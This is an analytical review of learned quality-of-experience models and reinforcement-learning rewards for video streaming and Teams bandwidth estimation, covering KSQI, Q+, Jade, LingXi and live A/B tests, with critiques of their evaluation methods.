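| Given the same stall, a better picture still gives the better total | p₁ + S(p₁, τ) ≤ p₂ + S(p₂, τ) when p₁ ≤ p₂ |
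| A drop in quality followed by an equal rise is no better than no change | A(p, −Δ) + A(p − Δ, Δ) ≤ 0 |

S is never above zero, and a more negative value means a heavier penalty. To fit S, Duanmu and colleagues divide the range of picture quality and stall length into a grid. They then find the penalties at the grid points that bring the model closest to the mean ratings while keeping the surface smooth and obeying every constraint. This is a quadratic programme, so standard methods reliably find the best solution, which neural-network training does not guarantee.

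*Assessing the Quality-of-Experience of Adaptive Bitrate Video Streaming* tested KSQI and ten other models on SQoE-IV, after fitting nearly all of them to two older datasets. KSQI's predictions had the highest rank correlation with the mean scores, 0.699, compared with 0.541 for the MPC formula. Most of that gain seems to come from the measure of picture quality, because a formula that differs from MPC's only in using a perceptual quality measure reached 0.692. The two machine-learned models scored about 0.67, slightly below this modified formula. On a second rank measure, KSQI led the modified formula by more, 0.575 to 0.495. The team that ran the test had also designed KSQI, but the test does show that KSQI performs well on sessions unlike its training data.

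KSQI's fitting method can also be read as Bayesian. The constraints and the preference for smoothness act as prior beliefs, and the ratings determine which function to choose from those the beliefs allow. Duanmu and several of the same colleagues later published BSQI, a Bayesian model that also combines prior knowledge with ratings. Both models still fit mean scores, so they have the problems of averaging. KSQI also assumes that each stall and each change in quality adds its effect independently, so it cannot represent, for example, a viewer who forgives the first stall but not the third.

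### A network that cannot reward stalls

Q+ uses a monotonic network, which guarantees less than KSQI does but can represent how events in different chunks interact. Like Jade's neural model, it sees the stall time, bitrate and VMAF of the last seven chunks. Jiang and colleagues rearrange these 21 numbers before the network receives them:

- The seven stall times, with their signs reversed, go in with weights that cannot be negative.
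- The lowest bitrate and the lowest VMAF in the window also go in with non-negative weights.
- The amounts by which each chunk's bitrate and VMAF exceed those minimums go in with unrestricted weights.

All weights in the later layers are non-negative too. If a stall gets longer, its reversed value falls, so the output of every first-layer unit falls or stays the same. Without negative weights, the later layers cannot turn a fall into a rise, so the final score cannot go up, whatever the network learned from the ratings.

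The guarantee for picture quality is deliberately weaker. Raising the quality of a single chunk can create a jarring jump, which some viewers may dislike. The network therefore guarantees only that the score won't fall if every chunk in the window improves by the same amount. It learns the effect of uneven changes from the ratings.

Non-negative weights normally limit the shapes a network can represent, so Jiang and colleagues use a mix of activation functions (the curves applied inside each unit) to restore some flexibility. A final function keeps the output between −1 and 1.

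A monotonic network only rules out errors of direction, such as scoring a longer stall as better. It may still give a five-second stall almost no penalty, or weigh stalls wrongly against picture quality.

Jiang and colleagues tested their models on each rater separately, training on 80% of the person's scores and testing on the rest. These are the averages over raters:

| Model | Ordinal identity rate | Cardinal identity rate | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
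|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve's formula | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Jade's linear formula, same for everyone | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Personal linear formula | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Personal plain network, ordinal loss only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Personal monotonic network, ordinal loss only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Personal plain network, full loss | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
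| Personal monotonic network, full loss | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The cardinal comparisons help the networks. They raise the monotonic network's ordinal identity rate from 0.81 to 0.89, although they come from the same ratings.

The benefit of personal models is unclear. A personal linear formula scores 0.72, and one shared by everyone scores 0.71. The large gain comes from replacing the linear formula with a network, but the comparison doesn't include a single network trained on everyone's ratings, so we can't tell how much of that gain comes from knowing the individual and how much from using a more flexible model.

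The monotonicity constraint doesn't improve accuracy here either. With the full loss, the plain network beats the monotonic one on two measures, ties on one and loses on one. The argument for the constraint comes from sessions that the raters never saw, where the plain network gave high scores to some with long stalls or poor pictures. Jiang and colleagues also found that removing the constraint hurt the resulting policy more than any other change they tested.

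The highest figures in the table deserve some caution. Even a model that predicted a person's opinion of every session exactly would not match their scores perfectly, because people score inconsistently. If two sets of scores from the same person correlate at 0.6, the best possible model would correlate with either set at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. For a model to reach 0.85 to 0.90, the two sets would have to correlate at least at about 0.7 to 0.8. People may well be that consistent within one sitting, but the high figures could also come from how the data was split. SQoE-IV has only five clips and nine network traces, so a random split puts sessions very similar to most test sessions into the training data, such as the same clip on the same trace with the other encoder, and the results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would predict scores for a new video.

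The table leaves out the models that Jiang and colleagues trained by regression, which means fitting the scores directly. These models had correlations of about zero, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to shifts in a person's scores between sittings. That explanation seems insufficient, because repeated scores mostly correlate above 0.6 and a regression should find some of that signal. A fault in the set-up is at least as likely. BSQI also had a rank correlation of only 0.02, which is hard to reconcile with the good results of the closely related KSQI in the other two papers. This comparison is therefore weak evidence against regression, even if the general argument for using pairs is sound.

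The identity rates also cannot be compared between the two papers. Pensieve's formula scores 61% in one and 70% in the other, partly because Jiang and colleagues count every difference under 10 points as a tie.

### From a session score to a reward for each chunk

An experience model trained on SQoE-IV scores about half a minute of video at a time, but training the policy requires a reward after every chunk. Jade and Q+ therefore score a sliding window of the seven most recent chunks after each download and use that score as the reward for the latest decision. During training, Jade blends the scores of its neural and linear models.

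This gives the policy frequent feedback, but it also changes how much each event counts. In a 48-chunk video, a stall before chunk 10 stays in the window until chunk 16 and so affects seven rewards. A stall before chunk 47 affects two rewards, and a stall before the last chunk affects only one. The total reward therefore gives less weight to stalls in the last six chunks. In the Waterloo data, about 60% of raters were influenced more by poor quality at the end of a clip than at the beginning, so for them this weighting is backwards. The distortion is considerable in a short video but small in a long one.

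The two systems also train the model to do different things. Jade's neural model learns to score a complete seven-chunk session. Reinforcement learning then adds up many overlapping scores, but no rater judged that total. In Q+, the session's score during training is the average of the scores at each step, so the policy maximises nearly the same quantity that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the ratings, apart from the discount on later rewards. This design is more consistent, although the Q+ model has still only been fitted to seven-chunk clips.

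A model can rank every session correctly and still be a poor reward, because reinforcement learning adds scores and so depends on the distances between them. Suppose a bad session scores 0, an acceptable one 1 and a good one 2.2. A risky policy that produces good and bad sessions equally often averages 1.1, so it beats a safe policy that always produces acceptable ones. If the good session scored 1.8 instead, the ranking of sessions would be the same, but the risky policy would average 0.9 and lose. The identity rate for pairs of sessions doesn't test these distances, but the cardinal comparisons in Q+ do, at least roughly, and that may be a better reason to use them than the gain in accuracy.

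Finally, Q+ rescales the model's output from the range −1 to 1 to a reward between 0 and 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, which fits within the range of −10 to 10 that its learning algorithm can represent. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant to every reward if the number of chunks is fixed. If viewers could leave early, the constant would matter, because each additional chunk would bring a reward even when the viewing experience was poor.

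### Scoring a whole session, with labels from a formula

*User Preference-Based Dynamic Optimization of Quality of Experience for Adaptive Video Streaming* (2025) describes a model that reads an entire recorded session, rather than a sliding window, and gives it a single score that replaces the usual reward. The model is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward, so in principle it can learn that an early stall affects how a viewer feels later. It trains on pairs of sessions with a loss like Jade's. The policy then learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can change the policy.

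A whole-session score avoids the overlapping windows but gives the policy less information about its individual choices. If a session contains 47 good decisions and one that causes a long stall, the score doesn't show which decision was bad, and the training algorithm can only identify it by comparing many sessions.

The bigger problem is that a program generated the preference labels, although the paper presents the network's scores as subjective preferences. For each pair of sessions, the program compared either their total rewards or a weighted sum of their picture quality and stall time, and marked the session with the higher value as preferred. The network therefore learned to approximate a formula. The paper leaves the use of real ratings to future work.

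Replacing the ordinary reward with the network's score raised average QoE, again computed by a formula, by about 11% over a version of Pensieve trained with PPO. No viewer supplied any of the labels, so better knowledge of viewers can't explain the gain. It may come from easier training or from a difference between the two formulas.

The paper also shows how easily a pairwise reward can go wrong, because it defines its labels in two opposite ways. In the description of the data, a label of 1 means that the second session is better, but in the description of the loss it means that the first is better. Given the results, this is probably only a mistake in the text. In working code, the same mistake would train the network to score the worse session higher in every pair, and its accuracy would look just as good if the test labels were reversed too.

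## What have deployed services gained from learned models of experience?

Two large services have built models of their own users' experience and tested the results live. Microsoft Teams trains its bandwidth estimator on a learned reward. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, uses a model that predicts when viewers will leave, and adjusts its streaming algorithm to keep them watching. Both report small average gains and some evidence that people on poor connections gain the most.

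### From human ratings to a reward in Teams

Khairy and colleagues built their reward in stages. They first ran calls between pairs of laboratory machines through software that imitates packet loss, bandwidth limits and other network faults. People rated the received sound and picture from 1 to 5. One neural network learned to predict the audio ratings from the received sound, and another learned to predict the video ratings by comparing the received picture with the original.

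Neither network is practical in a real call, because both need too much computation, the audio model needs the raw sound of private conversations, and the video model needs the original picture, which the receiving device doesn't have. Khairy and colleagues therefore trained a lighter model to reproduce each network's scores. The light audio model uses statistics such as the receiving rate, jitter and how often the software had to conceal lost packets. The light video model uses resolution, compression level, freezes, frame rate and the size of the video on the user's screen. The size lets the model give less credit for detail the user can't see.

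| Comparison | Correlation, audio | Correlation, video |
|---|---|---|
| Large model with human ratings | 0.951 | 0.985 |
| Light model with large model | 0.972 | 0.998 |

The weighted average that serves as the reward uses the light models' scores:

r = α × audio quality + (1 − α) × video quality

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the paper doesn't give its value. This last step is another hand-built formula. It assumes that audio and video quality add up, so a blurred picture lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the participants can hear each other.

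### What the correlations guarantee

The light models' correlations of 0.972 for audio and 0.998 for video are with other models, not with people. If one measure correlates strongly with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third may correlate less strongly. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) explains this with geometry. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two sets of measurements, and in the worst case the angles add. For audio, correlations of 0.951 and 0.972 correspond to angles of 18.0 and 13.6 degrees, which add up to 31.6 degrees, or a correlation of 0.85. The formula in *when is correlation transitive* gives the same lower bound for audio and 0.97 for video. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the correlations multiply instead, to about 0.92 for audio and 0.98 for video.

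These bounds hold only if all the correlations come from the same calls. The copying step therefore does little damage on calls like the rated ones. Calls that differ from the rated ones are a greater source of uncertainty.

Mittag, Naderi and colleagues (2023), in *LSTM-based Video Quality Prediction Accounting for Temporal Distortions in Videoconferencing Calls*, describe the data behind the video model. They took ten source videos, each showing one or two people talking, and played them through Teams calls under 83 emulated network conditions. They cut a random six-second clip from each two-minute call, which gave 1,628 clips with an average of 17 valid ratings each. For validation, they held out the 329 clips from two of the source videos. Because the training and validation clips share the same 83 network conditions, the correlation of 0.985 is good evidence that the model works on new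 footage but weak evidence that it works on new kinds of network fault.

The clips also varied very widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Even PSNR, a simple measure of pixel differences, correlated with the ratings at 0.928. The model's typical error was about 0.2 points, so a correlation of 0.985 implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Real calls probably vary much less, since the average video score in the live test was 4.17 out of 5. If the standard deviation of their scores were 0.4, the same error would give a correlation of about 0.86.

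The model improves on VMAF for calls by accounting for freezes. VMAF ignores them, so it overrated clips with frozen pictures. Mittag and colleagues added measures of frozen and skipped frames and used an LSTM network. In one example clip, the predicted quality drops when the picture freezes and recovers when it moves again. A reward that missed freezes would do little to train a bandwidth estimator to avoid them.

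### An open competition in 2024

Before the live test, Microsoft offered audio and video scores of this kind to outside teams. Khairy, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ACM MMSys 2024 Bandwidth Estimation in Real Time Communications Challenge*, released data from 18,859 test calls over the internet and 9,405 calls over emulated networks. In a 2021 competition, teams had trained estimators in a simulator on network-based rewards, and the organisers concluded that such estimators might do poorly in reality. This time they asked for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy only on recorded data, and let teams choose their own reward.

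Seven teams submitted an estimator. The organisers tested all seven in 160 emulated calls, then ran the best four in 600 calls between machines around the world over 12 days. The score, out of 10, is the average audio score plus the average video score.

| Finalist | Reward used in training | Emulated calls | Internet calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaferct | Learned audio and video scores | 7.63 | 8.93 |
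| Fast and Furious | Learned audio and video scores | 7.51 | 8.70 |
| Paramecium | None (hand-written rules) | 7.53 | 8.34 |
| SJTU MediaLab | Network measurements | 7.51 | 7.89 |

The two finalists trained on learned scores did best over the internet. But the ranking was also based on learned scores, so those teams had trained on the kind of measure used to judge them, and the entries differed in data and design too. A third entry trained on learned scores came fifth in the emulated round, behind the hand-written rules. The winner performed about as well as the best of the six estimators that had produced the internet data, so offline training hadn't clearly improved on existing estimators.

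The emulated round gives better evidence on the narrower question of whether the most accurate bandwidth estimate also gives the best call. On slow links, Schaferct and the organisers' baseline had similar average squared errors, and both underestimated capacity by about 8% to 9% on average. But Schaferct's average overestimate was 9.3%, compared with 1.8% for the baseline, and it scored 6.47 to the baseline's 6.99. On fluctuating links, Fast and Furious had the lowest squared error, but it overestimated far more than Paramecium and scored lower. Judging by the learned scores, an overestimate seems to harm a call more than an underestimate of the same size, whereas a reward based on squared error would penalise both equally.

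### Training on a million recorded calls

For the deployed system, Khairy and colleagues collected about a million traces from real Teams calls. Each contains the packet statistics, the bandwidth estimates that Teams used at the time, and the scores from the light audio and video models. The estimates came from a rule-based estimator built on an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The paper reports 1.25 trillion training examples in total, which is probably a mistake. At one example every 60 milliseconds, that total would make the average call almost 21 hours long, whereas 1.25 billion would make it 75 seconds.

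Their training method extends implicit Q-learning (IQL), which the winning Schaferct entry also used. It trains three networks together:

- The critic predicts the return from making a particular bandwidth estimate in a particular situation.
- The value network predicts how good the situation itself is.
- The policy produces the bandwidth estimates and is the only one of the three that runs in a call.

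The recorded data covers only some of the possible estimates in each situation, because the old estimator never tried the rest. Ordinary Q-learning would look for the estimate with the highest predicted return, including among untried estimates, for which the critic's predictions are only guesses. One guess that was too high could then determine the policy. IQL avoids this by fitting the value network only to estimates in the recordings, using expectile regression, which gives a weight of τ to errors where the value is too low and 1 − τ to errors where it is too high.

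Suppose half the recorded estimates in some situation led to a return of 2 and half to a return of 4. With τ at 0.5, the fitted value is the average, 3. It is 3.4 with τ at 0.7, which the competition's baseline uses, and 3.8 with τ at 0.9. As τ increases, the fitted value moves towards the highest recorded return but never exceeds it.

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded estimates, each weighted by exp(βA), where the advantage A is the critic's prediction minus the value of the situation. The competition's baseline set β to 8, so an estimate with an advantage of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.2 and one with −0.1 gets 0.45. The policy therefore learns about five times as much from the better estimate.

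Khairy and colleagues extend the method by predicting a distribution of returns instead of a single average. The same packet statistics can arise on a network about to recover and on one about to get worse, and an average would hide the difference. Their critic and value networks therefore each describe the return as a mixture of three bell curves.

The loss function may undo this. It averages the squared distances between every curve in the prediction and every curve in the target. Suppose the target puts half its weight at 1 and half at 5, with curves of equal width. A perfect prediction has a loss of 8, because half of the comparisons are between 1 and 5. A prediction that puts everything at 3 has a loss of only 4. Training on this loss therefore favours the average over the correct distribution. The paper uses it because it takes less computation than an exact calculation, and reports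 that it works well in practice. The policy uses only the averages of the distributions anyway. The new method scored within 1.3 points of ordinary IQL on seven of nine standard simulated-robot tasks, so any general advantage looks small.

For their tests on emulated networks, Khairy and colleagues also chose among saved versions of each policy. They trained for 300 passes through the data and compared every fifth version with the old estimator. They then tried the three closest versions in test calls and reported the best. Choosing versions close to the old estimator keeps the policy near behaviour that the recordings cover, which limits how far it can exploit errors in the reward.

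### Results on emulated networks

Khairy and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 30 emulated network profiles against the old estimator and policies trained in four other ways. The table gives the change in reward relative to the old estimator, calculated from their results for each profile.

| Training method | Average change | Worst profile |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation of the old estimator | +0.027 | −0.063 |
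| Quantile regression | +0.057 | −0.055 |
| IQL | +0.063 | −0.040 |
| TD3+BC | +0.068 | −0.021 |
| Distributional IQL (the new method) | +0.085 | −0.008 |

Quantile regression is another way to predict a distribution of returns. TD3+BC trains a policy to maximise the critic's prediction, with a penalty for actions that differ from the recorded ones.

Nearly all the improvement came on bad networks. On fixed links of 3 megabits per second or more, the new policy's reward was within 0.01 of the old estimator's. The reward rose from 2.63 to 2.99 on a 1-megabit link with random packet loss, and from 3.44 to 3.83 on an 8-megabit link with bursts of loss.

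Plain imitation, which doesn't use the reward, achieved about a third of the new method's average gain over the old estimator, so the learned reward can't account for all of that gain. Imitation's gain came entirely from three lossy profiles, and on the other 27 combined it did slightly worse than the old estimator. A network that copies a rule approximately may smooth out the rule's overreactions to lost packets.

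The small worst-case loss doesn't guarantee safe deployment, as the paper says it does, because 30 profiles can't guarantee anything about networks outside the test. The test also judged the result by the training reward, so it shows that training raised the reward, but we can't tell from it whether people would notice.

### Two weeks of live calls

The live test is better evidence because it includes ratings from users. Khairy and colleagues first ran the new estimator in the background on a small group, then introduced it to more users in stages. The final A/B test randomly assigned more than 25 million calls to the old or the new estimator over two weeks. The main measure, registered in advance, was the poor call rate, the share of rated calls that users marked as poor.

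| Measure | Old estimator | New estimator | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio score | 4.4701 | 4.4702 | +0.00% | 0.0061 |
| Video score | 4.1700 | 4.1721 | +0.05% | 7 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Poor call rate | 1.80% | 1.60% | −11.41% | 0.0224 |

The change in audio is too small to matter. The p-value for video is tiny because every call has a video score, so the test could detect a very small change. Only some users rate their calls, so the poor call rate is much less certain.

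The two-sided p-value of 0.0224 means that the change is about 2.28 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 2% to one of about 21%. The new estimator probably did reduce poor ratings, but the reduction could be trivial or large.

The result seems to depend on a difference of only roughly 80 poor ratings. If the two groups were equal in size and the ratings independent, a standard error this large implies about 40,000 ratings in each group, with about 720 poor ratings for the old estimator and 640 for the new one.

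The test's 11% fall in poor calls is consistent with its 0.05% rise in the video score, because the first percentage is relative to a rare event and the second to an average of more than 4. Suppose that the new estimator improves only one call in 500, by a full point. The average score then rises by 0.002, or 0.05%. If users would otherwise have marked each of those calls as poor, the poor call rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, which is 11% of 1.8%.

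This explanation also fits the emulated results, where good links gained nothing and lossy ones gained up to 0.39 points. Most Teams calls presumably run over good links, so a benefit for the few bad ones would barely change the average. Other explanations are possible, though. The true fall in poor calls may be close to 2%, the people who submit ratings may differ from those who don't, or the new estimator may have improved something that the scores don't measure. The share of calls with very low scores in each group would help decide between these explanations, but the paper reports only averages.

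The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the learned reward, because it compared a trained neural network with a set of rules, so the reward, the recordings and the network all changed at once. A third group, using a network trained on the same recordings but with a hand-built reward formula, would have isolated the effect of the learned reward. Khairy and colleagues published the system in March 2026, in a conference track for deployed applications, and Teams now uses it in production.

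### Predicting when viewers will leave

Kuaishou's system, LingXi, uses a learned model to adjust an existing ABR algorithm for each viewer, rather than training a policy on the model's output.

*Towards User-level QoE* describes a disappointing five-day live test of the linear QoE formula at Kuaishou. The test compared the company's normal algorithm with one version tuned for picture quality and another tuned to avoid stalls. The version that avoided stalls scored best on the formula, but total watch time did not differ significantly, and each of the three algorithms led at some point during the test. The differences in quality and stalls were also small (at most about 0.5% and 2%), so viewers may have had little to notice.

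The team then looked for a measure that responds more quickly than watch time and chose the exit rate, the probability that a viewer leaves during a given segment of video. In 1.5 million viewing sessions, differences in picture quality were associated with changes in the exit rate of about 0.001, switches in quality with changes of about 0.01, and stalls with changes of about 0.1, up to 0.3. About 20% of viewers tolerated almost no stalling, while another 20% stayed through more than five seconds of it. These patterns come from logs and may partly reflect other differences between the sessions, but they suggest concentrating on stalls.

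LingXi's predictor is a small neural network that estimates the probability that a viewer will leave. Its inputs are the bitrate and throughput of the last eight segments, the viewer's recent stalls, the time between those stalls, and the time since a stall last made the viewer leave. It handles only segments with a stall. The system uses average statistics across all viewers for the effects of quality and switching, because one person's reactions to them are too weak to distinguish from chance.

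The team trained the model on about 100,000 records of stalls. On held-out stalls, it exceeded 95% in accuracy, precision (the share of predicted exits that happened) and recall (the share of actual exits that it predicted). When they trained and tested it on all segments instead, accuracy was barely above 60% and precision was about 20%, because people leave for many reasons unrelated to network conditions.

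The 95% figures are surprisingly high for predicting human behaviour from network data and a short history. If the same viewers appeared in both the training and the test data, some of the accuracy could come from recognising them. The model may also overestimate how many viewers leave after a stall. About four viewers stayed for each one who left, but the team discarded enough of the stayers to make the training groups equal. A network trained this way gives a probability of leaving of 0.5 where the true figure is 0.2. Unless the system corrects for this, it will choose settings that are too cautious.

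### From predicted exits to a setting

LingXi adjusts an ABR algorithm called HYB, which has no explicit formula for quality of experience. HYB picks the highest bitrate whose expected download time is less than β times the buffer, so a viewer who hates stalls should have a low β. On the 2-megabit link from the earlier worked example, with eight seconds in the buffer and four-second chunks, a β of 0.9 allows downloads of up to 7.2 seconds, and HYB picks 2.85 megabits per second. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the limit to four seconds, and HYB picks 1.85 megabits per second.

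After a viewer has had enough stalls, LingXi searches for a better β on the viewer's own device. The team set the trigger at two stalls, because waiting for more would improve the predictor but could take weeks. The search works as follows:

1. Bayesian optimisation proposes a value of β.
2. The system simulates a number of viewing sessions with that value. It draws the bandwidth for each segment from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the viewer's recent downloads, and updates the buffer accordingly.
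3. For each simulated segment, the predictor gives a probability of leaving, and a random draw decides whether the simulated viewer leaves.
4. The system divides the number of exits by the number of segments watched.
5. After several proposals, it installs the value with the lowest exit rate.

The simulation lets the system account for the later effects of a choice, but it is fairly crude. It draws each segment's bandwidth independently, so it rarely produces the long slumps that occur on real connections. To save computation, the system skips the search for viewers whose bandwidth is well above the highest bitrate, and runs it at most once or twice per day for each active viewer.

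The team says it doesn't let the predictor choose bitrates directly because the predictor needs hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary ABR decision, and because people's behaviour is too uncertain. Adjusting β instead leaves HYB's own protection against stalls in place, so a wrong prediction makes the algorithm somewhat too aggressive or too cautious but can't make it behave in an entirely new way.

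### What Kuaishou gained

In simulations, LingXi's personal settings raised the share of completed videos to 10.9%, from 7.6% with the best fixed setting. The ABR algorithm was RobustMPC, a version of MPC, and the simulated viewers left only after a fixed number of stalls or seconds of stalling. Real viewers also leave for other reasons, so the simulations exaggerate what better streaming can achieve.

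The live test covered 8% of Kuaishou's traffic for ten days. For the first five days, both groups used the ordinary algorithm, which allowed the team to measure existing differences between them. LingXi then ran in one group for five days. Relative to the other group, and after allowing for the earlier differences, the results were:

| Measure | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Total watch time | +0.146% | 0.043% |
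| Average bitrate | +0.103% | 0.015% |
| Total stall time | −1.287% | 0.103% |

The gain in watch time is statistically significant, with a 95% interval of very roughly 0.05% to 0.25%. It is also large enough to matter to the company. *KuaiFormer* (2024), which describes Kuaishou's system for selecting videos, calls an improvement of about 0.1% satisfactory on a platform with 400 million daily users. That system gained between 0.13% and 0.41% in three parts of the service, so choosing better videos can help at least as much as better streaming. LingXi's largest daily gain came on launch day, and five days is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

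The paper's most striking figure is a 15% reduction in stall time for viewers with less than 2 megabits per second. It comes from the detailed logs of one user in a thousand, and the main text says "up to 15%". Overall, stall time fell by 1.3%. If it fell by an average of 15% in this group and didn't rise for anyone else, the group could account for only about 9% of all stall time. Slow connections should account for a larger share than that, so 15% is more likely to be the best result within the group than the average.

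The system treated viewers differently, as its designers intended. Among viewers with more than ten stalls in a day, those who left more often after stalls tended to get a lower β, with daily correlations between −0.23 and −0.52. One viewer's β fell from 0.7 to 0.4 during a run of exits and rose again after the viewer sat through longer stalls.

LingXi's gains are better evidence for a learned model than the Teams test is for a learned reward, because only β changed in HYB. But LingXi's test compared personal settings of β with one fixed setting, so a simple rule that lowered β after every few stalls might have achieved part of the gain without a neural network.

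### Other recent systems

Kuaishou and Teams remain unusual in having tested such models on live users. *DeLoad* (2025) reports a seven-day live test of a related idea on a short-video service. The system predicts how long people will watch each video and uses the prediction to decide how much to download in advance. With the predictions, it had less stalling, lower bandwidth costs and longer total watch time than without them. However, its model predicts watch time rather than the quality of the viewer's experience.

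Newer work on learning controllers has mostly stayed in the laboratory. *ReForge* (2026) uses language models to revise ABR rules as new networks appear. In a real browser player on replayed network traces, its rules averaged a QoE score of 2.52, compared with 2.31 for RobustMPC and 1.86 for Pensieve. Playback stalled for 0.7 seconds per session with its rules and 1.9 seconds with RobustMPC, at about the same bitrate. *NetRL* (2026) trains controllers for several network tasks by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation, and leaves production traffic to future work. Its policy needs 15 milliseconds per decision and 7.9 gigabytes of memory at its standard precision. The Teams estimator takes about 0.6 milliseconds, so it can run every 60 milliseconds on an ordinary user's device.

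## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Answering this question requires measuring how well each reward model predicts people's ratings and how much people like the sessions that the resulting policy delivers. The identity rate measures the quality of the predictions. Judging the policy requires showing its sessions to people, which the evaluations of Jade and Q+ did not include. The Teams A/B test collected ratings from users, but it compared a policy trained on a single learned reward with an older rule-based system. For streaming, nearly all the evidence therefore comes from scores that another model gave the policies.

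### When the same model trains and judges

Huang and colleagues ran Jade and its competitors in a simulator and scored every session with Jade's neural model, which had also supplied part of Jade's reward. Suppose this model overrates sessions with several short stalls near the end. Training will push Jade towards such sessions, and the test will then count them as an improvement. The competing algorithms never trained on the model's scores, so they can't benefit from its mistakes in this way.

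Scoring a policy with the experience model that supplied its training reward still gives some information. Jade's test video was not among its training videos, so a high score shows that the policy learned to raise the reward in general and did not just memorise particular files. Scores can also show which of two training methods better optimised the same reward. A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, because the bias favours the policy. The scores don't show whether viewers would agree with them. Stall time and picture quality provide a partial check, because they don't depend on that model.

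Jiang and colleagues used a different kind of circular test for Q+. For each of eight SQoE-IV raters, they trained a monotonic network on all of that person's ratings and treated it as the person's true preferences. A second network of the same type started with none of the person's ratings, received a few scores from the first network after each round of viewing, and supplied the reward for the policy. The first network then judged the result.

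The reward and the judge are separate networks, so an error in the reward can lower the final score. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how many ratings the system needs, provided that people's preferences have the form of a monotonic network, which it can't test. The simulated people are also easier to learn from than real raters, because their scores come straight from the network's output and are more consistent.

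### Jade's case for accuracy

Huang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the reward model is positively correlated with the performance of the policy. They compared Jade, whose neural model has an identity rate of 75.47%, with algorithms that optimise less accurate models. The table shows how far Jade led each of them. The slow links are recordings from 3G mobile networks (the HSDPA dataset), and the fast links come from the FCC-18 dataset.

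| Algorithm | Identity rate of the model it optimises | Method | Jade's lead, slow links | Jade's lead, fast links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | 61.21% | Planning | 29.22% | 36.32% |
| Pensieve | 61.25% | Reinforcement learning | 28.82% | 1.47× |
| Fugu | 62.59% | Planning with a neural predictor | not given | 79.95% |
| Comyco | 66.95% | Imitation learning | 22.56% | 64.66% |

On the slow links, the results fit the claim, since Comyco optimises the most accurate of the competing models and came closest to Jade. They don't fit on the fast links, where RobustMPC, which optimises the least accurate model in the table, came closest to Jade and well ahead of Comyco. Three simpler algorithms there, one based on throughput and two on the buffer, came within 1.86% to 2.53% of Jade without optimising any experience model.

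The paper gives two different figures for Jade's lead over Comyco. In the abstract, Jade's improvements range from 8.09% to 38.13%, and in the introduction the 8.09% is the lead over Comyco. In the results section, that lead is 22.56%, and 8.09% is Comyco's lead over the other algorithms. The results section is probably right, because its figures are consistent with each other. If Jade's score is 100, a 22.56% lead puts Comyco at 81.6, about 5% above RobustMPC and Pensieve and 13% above the weakest algorithm. An 8.09% lead would put Comyco at 92.5, between 19% and 28% above the others.

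These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale of Jade's model has no meaningful zero. On the fast links, Jade's picture quality was 0.2% higher than RobustMPC's, its stall ratio 1.14% lower and its changes in quality 1.9% smaller, yet its score was 36.32% higher. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the timing of stalls and quality changes, which affects the neural model's score but not the simple totals. They may be right, but the model could also be rewarding something viewers wouldn't notice, and scores from the same model can't show which explanation is correct.

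The algorithms differ in how they make decisions as well as in what they optimise, and the paper's evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Huang and colleagues trained versions of Comyco and Jade on the same linear model, the two had similar picture quality and stalls, although Comyco learned by imitation and Jade by reinforcement. But Jade also beat PPO-ptx, a fine-tuning method aimed at the neural model's score, by 18.07%. It beat Comyco by only slightly more, so the training method could account for much of Jade's advantage.

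A cleaner test would keep the training method fixed and change only the reward. The paper contains one such comparison, and its result goes against the claim. Jade trained on the neural model alone scored 21.17% lower than Jade trained on the less accurate linear model, even though both were scored with the neural model.

### More ratings, and a different network

Q+ provides better evidence that accuracy helps. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of scores each simulated person gave per round, from 3 to 10, and kept the type of network and the training method the same. More scores led to faster learning and a better final policy. With 3 scores per round, Q+ only matched the best competing algorithm after eight rounds. With 5, it overtook all of them within three rounds, or 15 scores per person. They don't report how accurate the reward model was at each stage, but a network of the same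 type trained on more scores is very likely to be more accurate.

The simulated person's extra scores in each round were also for videos that the latest policy had delivered, so the reward model improved on the kind of sessions that policy was producing. A larger set of ratings of other algorithms' sessions might have helped less.

Another experiment seems to show that two equally accurate models can produce very different policies. The plain and monotonic networks both had an ordinal identity rate of 0.89. Yet when Jiang and colleagues removed four components of Q+ one at a time, replacing the monotonic network with the plain one lowered the policy's score the most. The result was the same when the number of scores varied from round to round.

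This calls for caution because the simulated people were monotonic networks, so the monotonic reward model had the same form as the preferences it was trained to learn. That advantage is partly legitimate, since few real viewers want longer stalls. But the simulated preferences also followed the network's rules for bitrate and picture quality, and real viewers' preferences may not follow those exactly.

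The networks also had far less data in the policy experiment, with 5 scores after the first round and 40 after the eighth. In the accuracy tests, they trained on hundreds of scores, 80% of a person's ratings. A built-in rule about stalls matters most when there are few ratings to learn from, so the plain network was probably less accurate throughout the policy experiment, even though it tied when it had plenty of data.

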